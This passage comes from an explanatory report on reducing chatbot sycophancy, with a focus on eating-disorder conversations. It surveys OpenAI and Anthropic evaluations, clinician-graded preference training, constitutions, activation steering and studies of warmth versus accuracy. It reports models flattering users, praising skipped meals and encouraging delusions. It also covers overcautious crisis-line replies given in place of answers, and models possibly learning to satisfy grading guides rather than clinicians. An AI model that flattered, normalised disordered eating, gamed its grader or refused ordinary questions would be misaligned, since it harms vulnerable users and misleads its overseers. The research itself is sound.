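| Area | Fall in poor replies in ChatGPT traffic | Fall in poor replies according to clinicians | Automated score, before and after |
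|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The traffic figures are OpenAI's own estimates and compare the update with the GPT-5 of 15 August 2025. For the second measure, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to compare the update with the older GPT-4o. For the third, software graded the updated and previous versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations in each area.

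The automated scores imply that failures fell by 61 to 94%, much more than the clinicians found. The different baselines may explain some of the gap. But OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to grade it, so the model may have learned to satisfy the guides better than it satisfies a clinician. The clinicians themselves agreed on whether a reply was acceptable only 71 to 77% of the time.

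One of OpenAI's sample replies answers a user who believes aircraft are stealing their thoughts. It acknowledges the user's fear, then states that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts." The reply is warm without agreeing, but the schizophrenia therapists described earlier would probably not contradict the belief so directly, because they try not to make a patient defend it.

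The three areas did not include eating disorders. OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for later models, but a cheerful remark about skipping meals is unlikely to count as an emergency.

### Anthropic's tests for sycophancy

Anthropic tests for sycophancy partly by having one Claude model play a user across dozens of exchanges and another grade the transcript. People spot-check the grades. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 each scored 70 to 85% lower than the earlier Opus 4.1 for both sycophancy and encouraging delusions. The company published only relative scores, so outsiders can't tell how often any of the models flattered a user.

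The same models did much worse when they took over older models' conversations. Opus corrected course only 10% of the time, Sonnet 16.5% and Haiku 37%. The test is hard because a model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more. Testers sometimes found the pushback excessive, and Anthropic reduced it in Opus. A developer can therefore make a model disagree more, but may decide not to because of how it feels to users. The results also show that a model can do very well on one test of sycophancy and badly on another.

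Anthropic reports better progress on long conversations about suicide and self-harm, where Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86% of the time, up from 56% for Opus 4.1. It thinks this is partly because the newer models are better at acknowledging what users believe without reinforcing it, which is roughly the difference between reply B and reply A. Anthropic doesn't mention a classifier for disordered eating when it describes its safeguards.

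### Changing the judges

One way to make a model agree less is to have clinicians use a written guide to choose the better reply in each pair used for preference training. The rest of the training stays the same.

Suppose ordinary raters choose reply A over reply B 60% of the time, but clinicians choose it only 10% of the time. If clinicians supply a share s of the judgements, the overall share that favours reply A is:

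0.6 × (1 − s) + 0.1 × s = 0.6 − 0.5s

Once clinicians supply more than a fifth of the judgements, most judgements favour reply B. If clinicians supply two-fifths, only 40% of judgements favour reply A. In the earlier worked example, that share was enough to cut reply A from half of the model's replies to 2%. These figures are invented, but they show that developers would not need clinicians to make every judgement.

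The clinicians' judgements would most affect the model's replies to messages like the ones they saw. If they saw only open disclosures of an eating disorder, the model might learn to be careful with those and still praise a user who mentions skipping lunch during a busy week.

### Writing down principles and reasons

Developers can also write a set of principles, often called a constitution, and have the model correct itself against them. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) sets out the main steps of this method:

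1. The model answers a user's message.
2. It criticises its answer in light of the constitution and writes a revised one.
3. Developers pair the original message with the revised answer and train the model on many such pairs.

A constitution might include a rule that the model should acknowledge a user's pride without praising restriction, because praise can strengthen an illness that the user has not mentioned. The model would then criticise its own reply A, rewrite it as something like reply B, and learn to give that answer straight away.

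Including the reason for a rule should help with cases the rule does not name. A bare rule against praising skipped meals does not cover a user who runs to make up for eating, but the reason behind it does. The content of the constitution matters too. One of the four constitutions in the study was for a "subordinate" agent and promoted obedience, which seems a poor basis for teaching a model to question a user's plans.

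OpenAI's equivalent document is its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) announced a new version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new section explains how a model should use earlier conversations and other context to understand what someone wants.

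The new Spec comes close to describing the problem with reply A. It warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what a person "really" wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Under the Spec, a model should consider how the user might see things with more information or time to think. It can raise those considerations but should leave the decision to the user. Reply B fits this well, because the chatbot asks about meals without telling the user that they are ill.

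Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks the Spec is solid but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The invented message about a busy week is a difficult case because the pride in it could be harmless.

The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news article that cites Reuters, reports that OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version. The company is exploring training methods to help them learn the principles.

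### Adjusting the model's internal activity

A third method changes the model's internal activity while it writes. At each step, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers collect replies that agree with users and replies that don't, record the activations for each kind, and find the difference between the averages:

v = average activations for agreeing replies − average activations for other replies

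The result, v, is a direction associated with agreement. The researchers then subtract some of it as the model writes:

new activations = old activations − α × v

The number α sets the strength of the change. If it is too small, the model still flatters people. If it is too large, the model may become cold, reject true statements or write badly. Developers can adjust α without retraining the model, so the method is easy to try.

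The method depends on researchers finding the right direction, and Jain and colleagues' results suggest that sycophancy may have several. A direction found by comparing answers to factual questions might have no effect on compliments about self-control.

*FIGS* notes that researchers have not yet established a way to fix sycophancy during training, and cites work in which models became sycophantic even after training on carefully filtered data.

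### Whether warmth causes the errors

If there is a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy, as Anthropic suspects, training a model to agree less will also make it colder.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested this by making models warmer. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then compared the original and warmer models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

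The warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to about 12 when the user said they were sad. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on each of the four tests was between 4.9 and 8.6 points, so the larger figures probably come from particular models or conditions.

Warm and original models refused harmful requests about equally often, so a safety test that counted only refusals would have missed the change. For three of the models, the researchers also trained versions on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These versions stayed about as accurate as the originals or improved, which suggests that the warmth, not the extra training, made the warm models less accurate.

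However, the rewriting instructions went beyond a friendly tone. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, prints the instructions in full. GPT-4o had to validate users' feelings and provide "sincere reassurance and encouragement". A model trained on thousands of reassuring replies may well reassure people who are wrong. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of warmth makes models less reliable, but another kind might not.

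Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute the conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They trained three small models on three versions of 15,870 ChatGPT conversations: one with the original replies, one with warm rewrites, and one with rewrites in a tone chosen to suit the subject. The models trained on the original replies also got worse, often at least as much as the warm ones. The researchers mainly blame the mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

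Both teams could be right if small models lose accuracy after almost any training of this kind, while larger ones lose it mainly when the training makes them warmer. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold comparison on larger models and used about a tenth as many conversations. Their smallest model was the only one whose general knowledge clearly declined after warmth training.

### Training warmth and agreement separately

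Shi and colleagues then built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that better matched the topics in the tests. In one version, the replies were warm when users needed emotional support, firm when they might want agreement, professional on medicine and safety, and direct on subjects such as mathematics. The table shows how often each model avoided siding with the user on a forced-choice test of sycophancy.

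| Training | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.7% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| ChatGPT conversations, original replies | 4.2% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT conversations, warm replies | 3.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT conversations, tone to suit the subject | 5.3% | 4.3% | 3.9% |
| Smaller matched set, tone to suit the subject | 9.6% | 7.9% | 5.6% |

Choosing the tone by subject helped, particularly for Llama, but even the best of these models sided with the user more than 90% of the time. Written instructions reduced Llama's agreement more than training did, but it still sided with the user 77% of the time under the best prompt. Shi and colleagues conclude that adjusting tone will not fix agreement and that developers must target it directly.

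The test provides little evidence on whether warmth increases sycophancy, because the original models were already so sycophantic that they could hardly get worse. The researchers also chose the tone based on where each example came from, not what the user had written. A message about a busy week that mentions skipping meals could need a reply that is direct, warm and firm at once.

*FIGS* measures agreement and warmth separately, in conversations where a simulated user sends five messages and the model replies to each. Seven rules cover the model's judgement, including whether it holds a position under pressure and keeps praise in proportion. Three cover whether the model acknowledges what the user has shared, describes it accurately and respects the user's choices. Reply A would fail the rule on praise. Reply C, the refusal with a helpline number, would probably fail the rule on acknowledgement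 because it ignores the user's pride. Reply B should pass both rules.

The researchers tested eight widely used models. Under sustained pressure, the models tended to give in. When told to put accuracy first, they tended to become cold, which the researchers call the "paternalism trap". The researchers deliberately made the scenarios hard by writing two versions of each and preferring the one that another model had failed on. An LLM judge scored the responses.

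These results show that telling a model to be accurate can make its replies cold, but they don't show that every form of training would do the same. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they say it is unclear whether this would preserve both qualities. Cheng's experiments on quarrels give some reason for optimism, because a friendlier style had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right.

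### Whether the improvement carries over

None of the studies described here tested a model on conversations about eating disorders before and after anti-sycophancy training. The evidence on whether the improvement would carry over to these conversations is therefore indirect, and it is mixed.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026). Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. If the same is true of sycophancy, teaching a model why praise can do harm might work better than training it on hundreds of examples of corrected praise.

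In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

mpathic's tests offer some evidence about eating disorders themselves. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released after its work with clinicians, avoided harm well on suicide but not on eating disorders, as one would expect if that work had improved the areas it covered and little else. On the other hand, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did best overall, is one of the models that Anthropic had found much less sycophantic. Two models from different companies differ in too many ways for either result to settle the matter.

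A user's emotions can also change a model's behaviour unpredictably. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models made more errors when users expressed sadness. When Shi and colleagues added emotional remarks to their test questions, the models became slightly less sycophantic, but most did worse on medical reasoning. The original Llama's score on the medical questions fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes offered crisis resources instead of an answer. Someone who mentioned being upset while asking an ordinary medical question could therefore get something like reply C.

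### The timetable without meals

A model that never flattered anyone could still write the weekly timetable without meals. The user asks for a plan, and the model fits in the appointments without expressing approval. Clinicians' judgements about compliments would not cover this case, and the model's activations may contain little agreement to subtract.

Some remedies for flattery could make this failure more likely. Ibrahim's cold rewrites removed reassurance and validation and kept to the information, while Shi's team used a direct tone for practical subjects. A model trained in either style might stop praising the user for not eating but still ignore the remark about meals and produce an efficient timetable, helping them plan a week without food.

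Winecoff and Klyman list general health advice and encouragement of disordered behaviour as separate risks, and developers need to test for both. Such a test would give a model the same remark about skipping meals twice, once in a chat and once with a request for a timetable. If anti-sycophancy training removed the praise from the first reply but left the second unchanged, it would have reduced validation of the behaviour but not normalisation.

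To avoid normalising risky behaviour, a model has to notice what its answer leaves out and connect that with what the user has said. Better use of context should help. Common Sense Media found that Claude tends to take earlier signs of distress into account when a later question seems harmless. Its full assessment (2026) describes the safeguards as strong within a conversation but liable to reset. OpenAI gives ChatGPT summaries of earlier warning signs, but in May 2026 these covered only self-harm and harm to others.

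Some of the rules in *FIGS* could catch the problem with the timetable. One requires the model to engage with relevant things the user has shared, and another requires the evidence to justify whatever the model helps the user do. A judge would still have to realise that the missing meals mattered, and might not if the user sounded cheerful about them.

For timetables, developers could train the model to include meals unless the user asks it not to. Most people would find the meals helpful or delete them, and the model would not have to guess who was ill. Someone fasting for religious reasons could say so. But the same failure can occur in a packing list, a travel budget or an exercise plan, so the training examples would need to cover many everyday tasks. The people who judge those examples would also need instructions to check replies for omissions.
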